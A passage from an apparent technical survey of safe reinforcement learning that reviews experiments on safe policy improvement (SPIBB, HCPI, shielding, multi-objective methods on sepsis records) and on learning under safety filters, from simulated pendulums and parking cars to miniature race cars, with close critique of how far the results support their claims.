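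The first test used the 25-cell grid from the worked example of the SPIBB bound. The agent starts in one corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner. It moves in the chosen direction 75% of the time, backwards 5% of the time, and to each side 10% of the time. The baseline's performance is 0.4 and the best possible is 0.6. At γ = 0.95, these values correspond to reaching the goal in roughly 18 and 10 steps, respectively.

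Ordinary batch learning estimates an MDP from the counts and adopts the best policy in that MDP. It beat the baseline on average, but it fairly often produced catastrophic policies, sometimes even from very large datasets. The baseline takes some actions so rarely that a large dataset may contain them only once or twice. If an action appears once, there is a 25% chance that the agent did not move in the chosen direction, in which case the estimated MDP assigns that accidental outcome a probability of 1. Optimizing the policy in this MDP then selects actions whose accidental outcomes look favourable.

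The mean did not improve steadily with more data, possibly in part because of how unseen actions were treated. Laroche's group gave these actions the lowest possible value so that the learner avoided them, but this protection ends once an action appears in the data a single time.

SPIBB avoided nearly all of these failures. Its only failure on the grid was slight and occurred with low thresholds and datasets of ten trajectories. With N∧ = 20, SPIBB was safe and still came close to the optimum on large datasets.

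The relaxed variant has no safety proof, but its worst runs were better than those of the version with the proof. This is probably because a reasonable baseline tends to choose better-than-average actions, so an action that is rare in the data is often a bad one, and only the relaxed variant can drop it. When Laroche's group collected the data with a uniformly random policy, a case the theorem does not cover, the proven version did slightly better. On these data, both versions had some unsafe results with thresholds of 10 or less and at most 20 trajectories.

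### Good and bad baselines

Laroche's group also generated a new random MDP for each repetition, with 50 states (25 according to the appendix), four actions, and four possible next states per action. The baselines had nine levels of quality, from 10% to 90% of the way from a random policy to the optimal one.

With the worst baselines, ordinary learning did very well on average and in its worst runs, while SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets because it kept copying the bad baseline. With the best baselines, only the SPIBB algorithms met the group's safety criterion in the worst 1% of runs.

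That criterion allows a small loss. The group describes a score of −0.5 as still good, on a scale where the baseline scores 0 and the optimum scores 1. Before rescaling, the optimum in these problems averaged about 0.6, so a baseline at the 90% level is at most about 0.06 below it, and a score of −0.5 means a loss of at most about 0.03.

### Settings far from the theory

Every algorithm in the comparison ran with settings for which its theory guarantees little or nothing.

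| Algorithm | Setting | Theory or usual practice | In the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB | Count threshold on the grid | About 33 million for a margin of 0.1 | Often 5 to 20 |
| HCPI | Confidence level | 95% | 10% |
| RaMDP | Penalty for rarely seen actions | 100 | 0.003 |
| Robust MDP | Final safety test | Required | Left out, because every policy failed it |

The competing methods used the best settings found in a search. For HCPI, a 10% confidence level gave the best compromise between average and worst-case results, and even at that level its worst runs on the grid were close to the baseline. RaMDP, which subtracts a penalty from the rewards of rarely seen actions, worked well on the grid only with a penalty parameter near 0.003. At 0.004 or above, the agent avoided the goal because it had few data there, and at 0.002 or below the penalty had almost no effect. The robust method,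 which maximises performance in the worst plausible MDP, learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful.

SPIBB worked over a much wider range of settings. This wider range matters more than its lead over a well-tuned competitor, because the owner of a cooling plant has only one dataset and cannot choose a setting by looking at the worst of 100,000 runs.

### Why 20 observations can be enough

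Suppose the agent on the grid needs to move up. The action "up" succeeds 75% of the time, while "left" moves the agent up only 10% of the time. After 20 observations of each, the estimated difference will be about 0.65, with a standard error of 0.12, so the learner will almost never misjudge which action is better. Even with five observations of each, the difference would be nearly three standard errors.

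The theorem has to cover much harder problems. It allows any cell to follow any other and assumes that the estimation errors in all states push the policy in the same harmful direction. On the grid, each action has only a few possible results, and many errors cancel. The possible loss in score is also small, since a policy that never reaches the goal scores 0, only 0.4 below the baseline.

Thresholds of this size would be much less reliable where the danger is rare. In the first section's invented example, the new cooling policy overheats a room on one day in 50. There is a 67% chance that 20 days of records would contain no overheating, in which case SPIBB would treat the policy's actions as well observed and harmless. Neither the grid nor the random MDPs include a rare but severe failure. The results show that the proof is extremely loose for mild problems, but they don't justify a threshold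 of 20 for a plant that can fail badly.

### A helicopter and a neural network

Laroche's group tested the neural-network version, SPIBB-DQN, on a simulated helicopter with two continuous variables for position and two for velocity. The helicopter has to land near one corner of a square and gets the lowest score, −1, if it flies too fast or lands far from that corner.

Trained on 10,000 recorded transitions, an ordinary deep Q-network (DQN) averaged −0.5, well below the baseline, and its worst 10% of runs had the lowest possible score. SPIBB-DQN had a higher average than the baseline at every threshold of 1 or more, and did better than the baseline in the worst 10% of runs at thresholds of 8 or more.

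This evidence is weaker than 300 runs per setting would suggest, because the runs came from only 20 datasets, with 15 training runs on each. The worst 10% contains 30 runs, which could all come from two datasets that happened to be poor.

The same experiments also show why redrawing the data matters. Ordinary DQN averaged 1.7 in a preliminary test on a single dataset but −0.5 over the redrawn datasets, so the single-dataset test greatly overstated its performance.

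### HCPI in three simulators

Thomas and colleagues tested HCPI, with an allowed error rate of 5%, on three problems: a 4×4 grid, mountain car, and a marketing simulator built from a large company's data, in which the policy chooses advertisements for visitors to a web page.

On mountain car, HCPI with the exact bound never changed the policy when it had 50 trajectories. It found improvements with 900, or with 400 when the search was restricted to mixtures with the baseline. The approximate bounds needed less data, and all three versions found an optimal policy with 5,000 trajectories. For comparison, on the 4×4 grid, conservative policy iteration would have needed more trajectories than the group's plots covered to make a single safe change.

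The group also ran Daedalus, the incremental version of HCPI. With 200 trajectories on mountain car and an approximate bound, it reached an average return of 0.70 to 0.86, compared with about 0.6 for a single round of HCPI. Better policies produce data from higher-return parts of the problem, which makes further improvements easier to confirm.

In these incremental runs, HCPI accepted no bad policy on the grid or in the marketing simulator, and its error rate on mountain car was below 0.6%. These rates suggest that the bounds, including the approximate ones, are cautious in practice. But the marketing curves average only ten trials, and ten trials without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to 26%. The runs also used the version of HCPI that keeps old test data, and its guarantee is strict only until the first change of policy.

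### Insulin dosing for a simulated patient

The problems so far have a single score. Seldonian algorithms let the user add separate constraints, and diabetes treatment is a natural use for them, since insulin lowers blood glucose but too much of it can be fatal. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Example*, a tutorial for a software library of such algorithms, uses the standard formula for an injection before a meal:

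injection = carbohydrates / CR + (glucose − target) / CF

A physician adjusts CR and CF for each patient. With CR = 10 and CF = 20, a patient who eats 60 g of carbohydrates when their glucose is 50 mg/dL above the target injects 60/10 + 50/20 = 8.5 units.

The baseline policy draws CR from 5 to 15 and CF from 15 to 25 at random each day. From 2,500 simulated days, the algorithm has to find a narrower range that keeps glucose closer to the target, without lowering a separate score for low glucose. When the developers let the algorithm choose the size of the new range, it overfitted by shrinking the range to only a few recorded days, so they fixed the area at a third of the original.

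This is a lenient test. It uses one of the simulator's 30 virtual patients, which the developers chose because its glucose was less volatile. Many of the others reached physically impossible values within hours at every reasonable setting. The constraint also hardly conflicts with the main goal. The baseline's main score is about −6.1, of which −5.4 comes from glucose below the target, so optimizing only the main score would probably also reduce low glucose. A patient whose main problem was high glucose would be a harder test, because extra insulin would improve the main score but make low glucose more likely.

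### Several objectives and hospital records

*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) extends Soft-SPIBB to several rewards. The user chooses how to weight the rewards, but the new policy has to do about as well as the baseline on each one. In every state, the algorithm therefore requires the new policy's estimated advantage over the baseline to be nonnegative for each reward, and it keeps Soft-SPIBB's error budget ε.

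The simulated test of multi-objective SPIBB used 100 random 10×10 grids with pits. One reward measured how fast the agent reached the goal, and the other measured how long it spent in pits. A run failed if the policy was worse than the baseline on either reward. Learning from the weighted sum of the rewards alone failed often, however much data it had. The advantage condition without the error budget also failed often on small datasets but improved with more data. Multi-objective SPIBB with a small enough ε, and a version of HCPI with a test for each reward, kept the average failure rate below the permitted 10%.

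Here too, the result is better than the theorem guarantees. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the smallest budget in the main test, the guarantee allows a loss as large as the highest possible return. The 10% limit applies to the average over many grids, baselines and user preferences, so some combinations may have failed more often.

Satija and colleagues then used records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They grouped 48 clinical variables into 750 states, and grouped doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) into 25 actions. A policy gained 100 points if the patient survived and lost 100 if the patient died. A separate score counted treatments that appeared fewer than ten times in the training data. The table shows doubly robust estimates, averaged over ten random splits of the patients.

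| | Survival score, weighting survival only | Rare treatments, weighting survival only | Survival score, weighting both | Rare treatments, weighting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Weighted sum, no safeguards | 97.7 | 27.6 | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| Multi-objective SPIBB | 66.1 | 13.4 | 86.8 | 2.5 |
| Multi-objective HCPI | 66.0 | 13.4 | 86.4 | 2.6 |

A survival score of 97.7 would mean that almost every patient survived. The estimate is much more likely to be wrong, because learning without safeguards chose treatments about which the records contain little information. The SPIBB results are also odd, because the estimated survival score rises from 66.1 to 86.8 when the user puts less weight on survival. This may come from the tuning of ε or from errors in the estimates, but it is a reason not to read the 86.8 as lives saved.

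The comparison of recommended treatments is more convincing because it needs no estimate of outcomes. In 722 of the 750 states, clinicians most often gave no vasopressors. The policy learned from survival alone recommended them in 562 of these states, while SPIBB with both scores did so in 93. SPIBB thus stayed much closer to normal practice, although we can't tell from these data whether its 93 departures would help. Satija and colleagues warn that unrecorded factors may have influenced the clinicians' choices and that the policies are not ready for use in intensive care.

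### SPIBB with a shield

The policies that SPIBB copies may be dangerous. Galesloot and colleagues address this with a four-stage method that computes a shield from the same dataset and applies it to both the baseline and the improved policy.

**An interval for every transition.** The user lists which transitions are possible. For each one, the method estimates a probability from the data and adds a margin on both sides:

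margin = √( ln(2/δ_T) / 2N )

N is the number of times the action appears in the data for that state, and δ_T is the total permitted error probability δ divided by the number of possible transitions. The result is an *interval MDP*, which contains the true MDP with probability at least 1 − δ. In a problem with 800 possible transitions and δ = 0.1, the margin is 0.22 after 100 observations and 0.07 after 1,000.

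**The worst-case risk.** The user also lists the unsafe states and the target states. A model checker computes the probability of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state:

Q(s, a) = min over allowed probabilities of Σ T(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), where V(s) = max over a of Q(s, a)

T is the transition probability, and V is 1 in target states and 0 in unsafe ones. The shield allows an action if Q(s, a) is above 1 − θ. Suppose an action leads either to the target or to a trap, and the estimated chance of the trap is 5%. After 1,000 observations, the worst-case risk is 12%, and a shield with θ = 0.2 allows the action. After 100 observations, the worst-case risk is 27%, and the shield blocks it.

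The method creates a shielded baseline by setting the probability of each blocked action to zero and dividing the removed probability equally among the allowed actions. If the baseline's probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the shield blocks the first action, the other three probabilities become about 0.43, 0.33 and 0.23.

SPIBB then runs as usual, except that it copies the shielded baseline and treats every blocked action as uncertain, however often that action appears in the data. This prevents blocked actions from returning to the policy.

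If the intervals contain the true MDP, the worst-case risk within them is at least as high as the true risk, so every allowed action also meets the risk threshold in the true MDP. The intervals can contain the true MDP only if the list of possible transitions is complete. If an engineer left out the failure of a compressor, for example, they could not contain the true plant. The safety theorem also assumes that every state has at least one action within the threshold. Where none exists, the program allows the action closest to the threshold and any others of similar risk, and the safety guarantee no longer holds. This is most likely with small datasets, because they produce wide intervals, which raise the worst-case risk.

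The guarantee of improvement is relative to the shielded baseline, not the original. If the shield removes a risky but profitable action, the final policy may earn less than the policy already in use without violating the guarantee. SPIBB's proof also requires data from the policy that SPIBB copies, but here the data come from the unshielded baseline, and Galesloot and colleagues give no new proof for this case.

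They tested the method on four problems, with 1,000 repetitions each.

| Problem | States | Unsafe event | Permitted risk θ | Count threshold | Random part of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | 50 | Entering a trap | 0.2 | 3 | 50% |
| Wet Chicken | 26 | Going over the waterfall | 0.2 | 7 | 95% |
| Frozen Lake | 64 | Falling into a hole | 0.2 | 3 | 50% |
| Pacman | 117,649 | Meeting a ghost | 0.01 | 3 | 50% |

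The shield generally improved average performance and performance in the worst 1% of runs, with the largest gains on small datasets. With enough data, the shielded and unshielded versions performed about equally well. A shield also helped DUIPI, a different SPI algorithm that penalises uncertain actions. The result was clearest in Pacman, where the agent crosses a 7×7 maze with two randomly moving ghosts. The worst 1% of runs with the shield did better than the average run without it at every dataset size.

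The shielded algorithms had this advantage partly because they knew which states were unsafe and which transitions were possible, while ordinary SPIBB had to learn about danger from the recorded rewards. At least half of the baselines' behaviour was also random, so the shield had many unsafe actions to remove. A carefully designed industrial controller would probably benefit less from shielding.

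The safety measurements are indirect. Only unsafe states carry negative rewards in these problems, so a negative average return proves that a policy sometimes enters them, but a positive return does not rule this out. In Wet Chicken, the safety condition ends when the boat reaches its target, the edge of the waterfall, so it does not cover a fall afterwards.

More data can make the shielded baseline worse, because as the intervals narrow, more actions pass the fixed threshold, including some that are actually risky. Galesloot's group chose thresholds that worked well on small datasets and kept them for large ones.

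### Larger benchmarks

Researchers who study offline learning on bigger problems often use D4RL, a collection of fixed datasets that includes recordings of simulated walking and running robots. In *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) compared one large policy update with several smaller ones on nine D4RL tasks. They trained each setting four times with different random seeds and mainly reported mean scores.

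This design answers their question about average performance, but it hardly tests safe improvement. The four runs share one dataset, so they do not test the effect of an unlucky draw of the data, and four runs are too few to estimate the worst 1%. The main comparisons are between algorithms and do not use the policy that collected the data as a reference.

That reference can change how a result is judged. D4RL scores run from about 0 for a random policy to about 100 for an expert. On two datasets recorded from experts, some of Choi and colleagues' multi-step policies, which were meant to improve on the recorded policy, collapsed and lost much of its performance. Repeating such an experiment on 1,000 redrawn datasets would take 250 times as many training runs as using four seeds, which is probably why studies that redraw the dataset many times have mostly used small problems.

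## Simulation studies of learning under a safety filter

An engineer can add a safety filter after a policy has finished learning, or keep the filter on during training. Adding it afterward leaves training unchanged, but the policy has not been trained with the filter's corrections. Filtering during training also protects the machine from the policy's early mistakes, but the policy then learns from some actions that the filter has changed. Simulation studies have tried both approaches, and they also give some idea of how much a filter reduces performance.

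### A pendulum that must not overshoot

Wabersich and Zeilinger first demonstrated their predictive safety filter on a simulated pendulum. The policy has to swing the pendulum from hanging (0°) to upright (180°) while keeping its angle between −60° and 185°. The motor delivers at most 0.6 Nm, less than the 0.74 Nm needed to hold the pendulum horizontal, so the policy has to build up momentum without letting the pendulum go more than 5° past the top.

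The initial data were few and all came from around the pendulum's hanging position. The filter's model consisted of polynomials fitted to these data. The filter's terminal safe set contained slow movements within 30° of hanging, where the motor can safely switch off. Every backup plan therefore had to return the pendulum to this set within 20 steps, or one second.

The policy's only adjustable parameter was the number of steps it applied full torque in one direction before switching to full torque in the other. Learning consisted of trying different switching times in 3.5-second episodes, and the filter's model was updated after each episode.

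The pendulum reached the top after eight episodes without violating any constraints along the way. The filter intervened less often as its model improved. Without the filter, the learning policy violated the constraints.

This pendulum simulation shows that a filter can start with a poor model and let a policy explore further as data arrive. The evidence is a plot of one learning run, with no count of the unfiltered policy's violations. The score depended only on the angle at the end of an episode, so the policy did not have to balance the pendulum. The policy also had only one parameter, so it avoided most of the difficulties that a neural network has when it learns under a filter.

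### Replacing, projecting and masking

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares methods that guarantee safety both during and after training, and sorts them by how they deal with unsafe actions.

| Method | Treatment of unsafe actions | Effect on exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Substitutes a fallback action or a random safe action | Tries the fallback very often, or all safe actions somewhat more often |
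| Projection | Substitutes the closest safe action | Concentrates on the boundary of the safe actions |
| Masking | Lets the policy choose only among safe actions | Keeps the policy's own way of exploring |

Predictive safety filters use projection, while shields use masking, which is harder when actions are continuous. Krasowski's group proposed a simple version of masking that shrinks the whole range of actions to fit the safe range. If actions run from −1 to 1 and the safe ones from −0.4 to 0.4, a choice of 0.5 becomes 0.2. But both ranges need the same centre, so if every action from −1 to 0.4 were safe, this version would still allow only −0.4 to 0.4.

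The benchmark ran five learning algorithms on two tasks: keeping a pendulum upright and stabilising a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions. All three methods kept the systems safe, and replacement performed best on average. This may be because random replacements spread exploration over all the safe actions, while projection repeatedly selects the same few at the boundary.

The ranking may not carry over to other tasks. In a stabilisation task, the goal lies well inside the safe set, so a good policy rarely needs to approach the limits. A racing car is fastest close to its limits, where random replacement would work poorly compared with choosing the closest safe action.

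### Credit for the wrong action

In the earlier example of a vehicle in front of a wall, the policy proposes an acceleration of +1 and the five-step filter returns 0.25. The reward at that step results from the applied acceleration of 0.25, but the simplest learning rule records it as the reward for +1. Every proposal between 0.25 and 1 leads to the same movement and the same reward, so the data contain no signal for lowering the proposal.

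*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this *action aliasing*. With several action variables, regions of proposals can become indistinguishable. Suppose a robot near a corner may move at no more than 0.2 m/s towards one wall and 0.3 m/s towards the other. Projection turns every proposal that exceeds both limits into (0.2, 0.3) m/s.

Some researchers make the projection the last layer of the policy's neural network so that training can take the filter into account. Aliasing then makes the derivative zero. For example, raising the proposal from 0.9 to 1.0 leaves the output at 0.25, so training has no direction in which to correct the proposal.

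*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) shows that projection generally disrupts Q-learning, which estimates the value of every action and picks the highest. For example, suppose only torques up to 0.2 are safe, and the estimated values are 10 for a torque of 1, 3 for 0.2 and 6 for −0.5. Q-learning picks 1 and the filter projects it to 0.2, although −0.5 is also safe and has twice the estimated value. Masking avoids this error by choosing the best action among the safe ones. For policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, Gros and colleagues found that simple corrections remove the bias that projection introduces.

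### Correcting the credit

One remedy is to record the action that the machine executed. This pairs the reward with the right action, but the policy did not choose that action if the filter changed it. Krasowski and colleagues consider this remedy suitable for off-policy algorithms, which can learn from any controller's data, and less suitable for on-policy algorithms such as PPO, which expect data from the current policy.

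If a PPO policy draws its proposals from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, the executed action, 0.25, is 7.5 standard deviations from the mean. Moving the mean 0.01 towards this action multiplies the action's probability density by 2.1, far outside PPO's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2. PPO would therefore stop learning from the action after a tiny step.

Another remedy is to keep the proposed action in the record and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes. The penalty can be fixed or proportional to the size of the correction. With a penalty of twice the correction, proposing 1 reduces the reward by 1.5 points and proposing 0.5 reduces it by 0.5, so training favors the smaller action. In the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, a penalty improved training.

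A penalty need not change which behaviour is best, because a policy can avoid it by proposing the filtered action. But many algorithms add random noise to their proposals to explore. If the best action is exactly at the limit, about half of the noisy proposals around it will exceed the limit and incur a penalty. The policy will then learn to stay farther from the limit than the task requires, and a larger penalty increases this distance.

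A third remedy pulls the policy directly towards the filtered actions. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, add the following term to PPO's training loss:

0.01 · ‖ policy's mean action − filtered action ‖²

This term has a useful gradient even where the reward is flat. The idea is not new. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* describes a 2021 loss proportional to the same distance.

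Ju's group tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. The filter relies on a safety critic, an ensemble of five networks that predicts whether the robot will stay on its feet for the next 25 steps, or half a second. If an action lowers the predicted safety too far, the filter uses a formula to compute a small correction, which takes very little time, unlike a predictive safety filter's search. Jun and Joa's parking filter takes 80 ms per step, and at that rate 100 million training steps would take 93 days on one computer.

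The policies were trained on flat ground and then tested with noisy actions, sudden pushes and uneven ground. The robot completed more episodes with this method than with PPO alone or with PPO and a learned barrier function, especially when disturbances were frequent. Judged on the last five steps of each episode, the critic classified 8% of the unsafe episodes on flat ground as safe, and 18% on uneven ground. A critic with a horizon of 50 steps was too cautious and tended to perform worse than one with a horizon of 25.

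These experiments support the combined method but do not isolate the effect of the extra loss term. Ju and colleagues report no comparison of the same critic and filter with and without that term, so the improvement could come mainly from the better critic.

### When a filter costs nothing in the long run

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a filter does not have to reduce long-run performance at all. Their theorem treats the filter as part of the environment, so the policy learns in a world where every action has a safe effect. It assumes that:

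- The filter is perfect. It replaces every action that could take the machine out of the largest safe set, and leaves every other action unchanged.
- Every training episode starts in this safe set.
- The machine, the rewards and the filter do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.

Let φ(s, a) be the action that the filter returns for proposal a in state s. The central step of the proof is the equation

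max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] } = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }

On the left, the policy may propose any action, but the machine executes only φ(s, a). A perfect filter always returns a safe action, and the policy can obtain any safe action by proposing it, so the set of possible executed actions is the same on both sides. Since the equation holds in every state and for every value function V, the best policy with the filter is exactly as good as the best policy that never leaves the safe set.

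The other parts of the theorem follow from treating the filter as part of the environment. The filtered environment is an ordinary MDP, so any algorithm that is proven to converge in such MDPs also converges here, as long as its usual conditions on exploration and step sizes still hold. The machine stays safe throughout training because the filter checks every action.

This result is compatible with aliasing, because the best executed action remains available even when many proposals lead to the same executed action. The theorem concerns the policy that training eventually reaches, so aliasing can still slow training. Aliasing can also leave a policy that depends on the filter, since a policy that constantly proposes dangerous actions may be optimal as long as the filter corrects them. Oh and colleagues therefore recommend deploying the policy with the filter used in training.

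The theorem compares the filtered policy only with other safe policies. In the first section's invented example, the new cooling policy earned 107.8 points a day but overheated a room on one day in 50, so it is excluded from that comparison, and a filtered policy might earn less.

### Conservative filters

No filter for a complex machine is perfect. If a filter is conservative and never changes an action it classifies as safe, the same argument shows that training can reach the best policy the filter permits. The loss is the difference in performance between that policy and the best safe policy.

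Suppose a delivery robot must always be able to stop within the 10 m it can see. If it can brake at 5 m/s², it can drive at up to 10 m/s. A filter whose fallback brakes at only 2.5 m/s² limits it to 7.1 m/s, so a long trip takes 41% longer. Training cannot remove this delay. But if the robot only drives through narrow corridors at 3 m/s, the same filter does not slow it down.

How often a safety filter intervenes is a poor measure of how much it reduces performance. UPSi, for example, still changed more than 80% of the drone policies' actions after training. The filter may have blocked useful actions, or the policies may have learned to rely on its corrections. Only comparing the resulting performance can distinguish these explanations.

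Predictive filters can also break the assumption that the filter does not change. After a failed search, the algorithm from Wabersich and Zeilinger plans with a shorter horizon, whose length depends on when it last found a full plan. The same proposal in the same state can then have different results, for a reason the policy does not observe. Their pendulum filter also updated its model after every episode, so the environment kept changing as the policy learned. The proof of convergence therefore no longer applies, although this does not make the machine unsafe.

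Oh's group tested two imperfect filters on a simulated two-wheeled car from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of standard test problems. In one task the car had to reach a goal among four pillars, and in the other it had to drive quickly around a circle inside a square wall. Both filters used a fallback policy learned by reinforcement learning. One filter switched to the fallback when a learned safety value was too low. The other, a form of model predictive shielding, simulated up to 100 steps of the fallback and accepted an action only if the car could come to a stop.

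| | Violations during training | Final score, goal task | Final score, circle task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter with simulated stops | None | About equal to no filter | Highest |
| Filter with a learned value | Fewer than without a filter | About equal to no filter | About equal to no filter |
| No filter, episode ends after a violation | Many | Reference | Reference |
| Constrained policy optimization | Many | Equal after much longer training | About equal after much longer training |

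Constrained policy optimization limits the average cost of violations but does not block individual actions. The methods in the first three rows used the same learning algorithm, and each method had five training runs per task. The filter with simulated stops had no violations across 1.25 million training steps.

These results show that an imperfect filter can be permissive enough for a task. They do not show how much the constraints reduce performance, because the unfiltered policy also lost all future reward when it hit something, and so had to learn to avoid collisions too. The theorem cannot explain the higher score on the circle task, because it guarantees equal performance at best. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter removed unproductive crashes, so more of the data came from useful driving. They also chose the threshold of the learned-value filter by trying several and keeping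 the one with the best score and fewest violations, which probably makes that filter look somewhat better than it would in a new task.

### Training with the filter or adding it later

*Safety Filtering While Training*, by Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, addresses whether to apply a safety filter during training or only afterwards. Oh and colleagues cite it as evidence that filtering during training prevents violations and speeds up learning. They also cite it among studies in which a policy that did not account for the filter kept proposing unsafe actions, making the machine oscillate. Their own experiments do not show which option is better, because they include no policy that trained without a filter and received one afterwards.

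Jun and Joa's parking simulation shows what can happen when the filter comes later. They trained four policies, one for each parking space, with a penalty for collisions but no filter. At every step the four policies predict four paths, with weights that depend on the car's distance from each space and its heading. Jun and Joa treat each path as the centre of a bell-shaped probability distribution and choose the safe path x that minimises

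−log [ α₁p₁(x) + α₂p₂(x) + α₃p₃(x) + α₄p₄(x) ]

where αₘ is the weight of manoeuvre m and pₘ is its probability density. Suppose there are two equally wide distributions with weights 0.7 and 0.3. The first manoeuvre is blocked, and the closest safe path is three standard deviations away, which multiplies its density by about 0.011. Its contribution falls to 0.008, while the unblocked second manoeuvre still contributes 0.3. The filter therefore switches to the second without a separate rule for switching.

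Jun and Joa compared this filter with two others. One follows only the manoeuvre with the highest weight. The other filters each manoeuvre separately and executes the result with the highest predicted reward within the horizon. The table shows how many of 50 runs ended in a parking space, with the average return in brackets.

| Layout and horizon | Highest weight only | Each manoeuvre separately | All manoeuvres together |
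|---|---|---|---|
| Wall blocks the preferred side, 10 steps | 0 (186) | 0 (243) | 48 (326) |
| Wall blocks the preferred side, 20 steps | 0 (213) | 0 (271) | 50 (366) |
| Open, 10 steps | 0 (189) | 0 (249) | 50 (338) |
| Open, 20 steps | 50 (382) | 17 (345) | 49 (360) |

No filtered run ended in a collision. In the open layout, the simplest filter failed every time with a 10-step horizon, but with 20 steps it always parked and had the highest average return. Its horizon mattered as much there as the choice of filter. Parking in any of the four spaces counted as success, which favours a filter that can switch to a different space during a run. This ability would be less useful to a driver who needed one particular space.

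The unfiltered policies had an average return of 528, but Jun and Joa measured this without any obstacles. The gap between 528 and 366 therefore overstates how much the filter lowers the return, because it includes the effect of the detour that any safe driver would have to make.

Their theorem does not give a better estimate. It limits the loss in return to

√2 · γε / (1 − γ)² · √δ̄

where ε is the largest absolute advantage and δ̄ the largest KL divergence between the filtered and original policies. As noted earlier, δ̄ is infinite for their filter, but the bound would be very loose even if the filter returned a distribution instead of a single action. Suppose γ = 0.95, ε = 0.1 and returns lie between 0 and 1, and the filter shifts a normally distributed action by 14% of its standard deviation. Then δ̄ is about 0.01 and the permitted loss is 5.4. Limiting the loss to 0.1 would require shifts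 of less than 0.3% of a standard deviation, which is too small to avoid any obstacle.

The stuck cars are one reason to think training with the filter could help. A policy that repeatedly got stuck at the wall during training would collect little reward there and could learn to choose another space. Nobody tested this in the parking simulation, although 200,000 training steps at 80 ms each would have taken less than five hours per policy.

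### When the filter and the simulator share a model

Jun and Joa's filter predicts the car's path with the same equations that move the simulated car. The 600 filtered runs without a collision therefore show that the solver found paths satisfying the constraints. They provide no evidence about a real car whose tyres slip or whose steering responds late, and more such runs would not help. In the earlier example of weak brakes, a simulator that assumed full braking strength would never show the collision.

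The same limitation probably applies to the filter with simulated stops in Oh's experiments. Safety Gymnasium gives the filter no equations of motion, so the filter's predictions presumably come from the simulator. In the Krasowski benchmark, the guarantee requires a model that covers everything the system can do. A violation would have revealed a mistake in the proof or the program, but the lack of violations does not test whether such a model exists for a real machine. The pendulum experiment was a somewhat harder test because the filter had to learn its model from data, but the simulated pendulum had no sensor noise or delays.

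Training under a filter can make model errors more dangerous. Projection turns many unsafe proposals into actions exactly on the boundary of what the filter allows, and without an intervention penalty, training does little to move the policy further away. If the filter misplaces that boundary, the machine will spend much of its time where the error matters. This effect doesn't appear in simulations where the filter and simulator share a model, because the boundary is then correct by construction.

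Ju and colleagues tested a filter whose model differed from the simulated environment. One version predicted each next state with the standard simulator, which did not include the uneven ground and pushes that the robot encountered. In one run, the filter's safety estimate fell to about 0.5 although the robot's actual next state scored close to 1, and the filter made unnecessary corrections. They warn that the same kind of error could hide an imminent fall. A version that learned the effect of actions from recorded data coped better with pushes and uneven ground, but did worse when action noise was very frequent. Both versions ran in the same physics engine, so an error in how it simulates contact between foot and ground would have affected both training and testing.

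## Experiments with robots, vehicles and human drivers

The filter's model never matches a physical machine exactly, and measurements arrive late and contain errors. Experiments on physical machines are slow and expensive, so most consist of a few laboratory runs.

### Miniature race cars

Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, gave an early demonstration on a 1:28-scale remote-controlled car. The car had to stay on a track 0.8 m wide, or about 22 m at full size. External motion-capture cameras measured its position and heading, and a program estimated the rest of its state.

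The filter models the car as a bicycle, with one front and one rear wheel, but includes nonlinear tyre forces, which matter in fast corners. It ran on a laptop 80 times per second and planned 60 steps (0.75 seconds) ahead. Each backup plan was meant to end in a terminal safe set around the centre line.

In one test, a person steered with a joystick, first normally and then deliberately badly, missing corners and swerving towards the wall. The filter changed both steering and throttle, and the car stayed on the track for the whole recorded lap. In another, a neural network learned to imitate an expert controller while driving the real car. During the first training episode the filter repeatedly stopped the network from cutting corners, but by the fifth it made almost no major interventions.

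These tests showed that a predictive filter can run fast enough for a small, agile machine. They don't give a failure rate, because Tearle's group reports neither the number of runs nor a comparison without the filter. The filter also met the conditions of its theorem only approximately. Its track limits and terminal set were soft constraints, so that the car would still receive a command if no plan could satisfy them. The terminal set was designed for track segments of constant curvature, and the guarantee does not strictly hold where segments meet. Tearle and colleagues accepted this because the car handled the transitions well in practice.

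*Chronos and CRS* (2022) describes another miniature car and its control software, includes a version of this filter, and compares the car's simulated and real paths.

### Chattering

A filter that minimises only the present correction does not intervene until it must. It lets the controller run up to the boundary, corrects it sharply, and accepts its proposals again as soon as they are safe. The controller then returns to the boundary and the cycle repeats, which is called chattering. Chattering makes the motion jerky and can also weaken the safety guarantee, because engineers may have measured the model's error only during smoother motion.

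Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, reduce chattering by counting future corrections too. Their filter simulates the controller for M steps to predict its proposals, then chooses the safe plan that minimises

‖c₀‖² + 0.85·‖c₁‖² + 0.85²·‖c₂‖² + … + 0.85^(M−1)·‖c_(M−1)‖²

Here cⱼ is the difference between the planned action and the predicted proposal j steps from now. With M = 1, this is the ordinary predictive filter.

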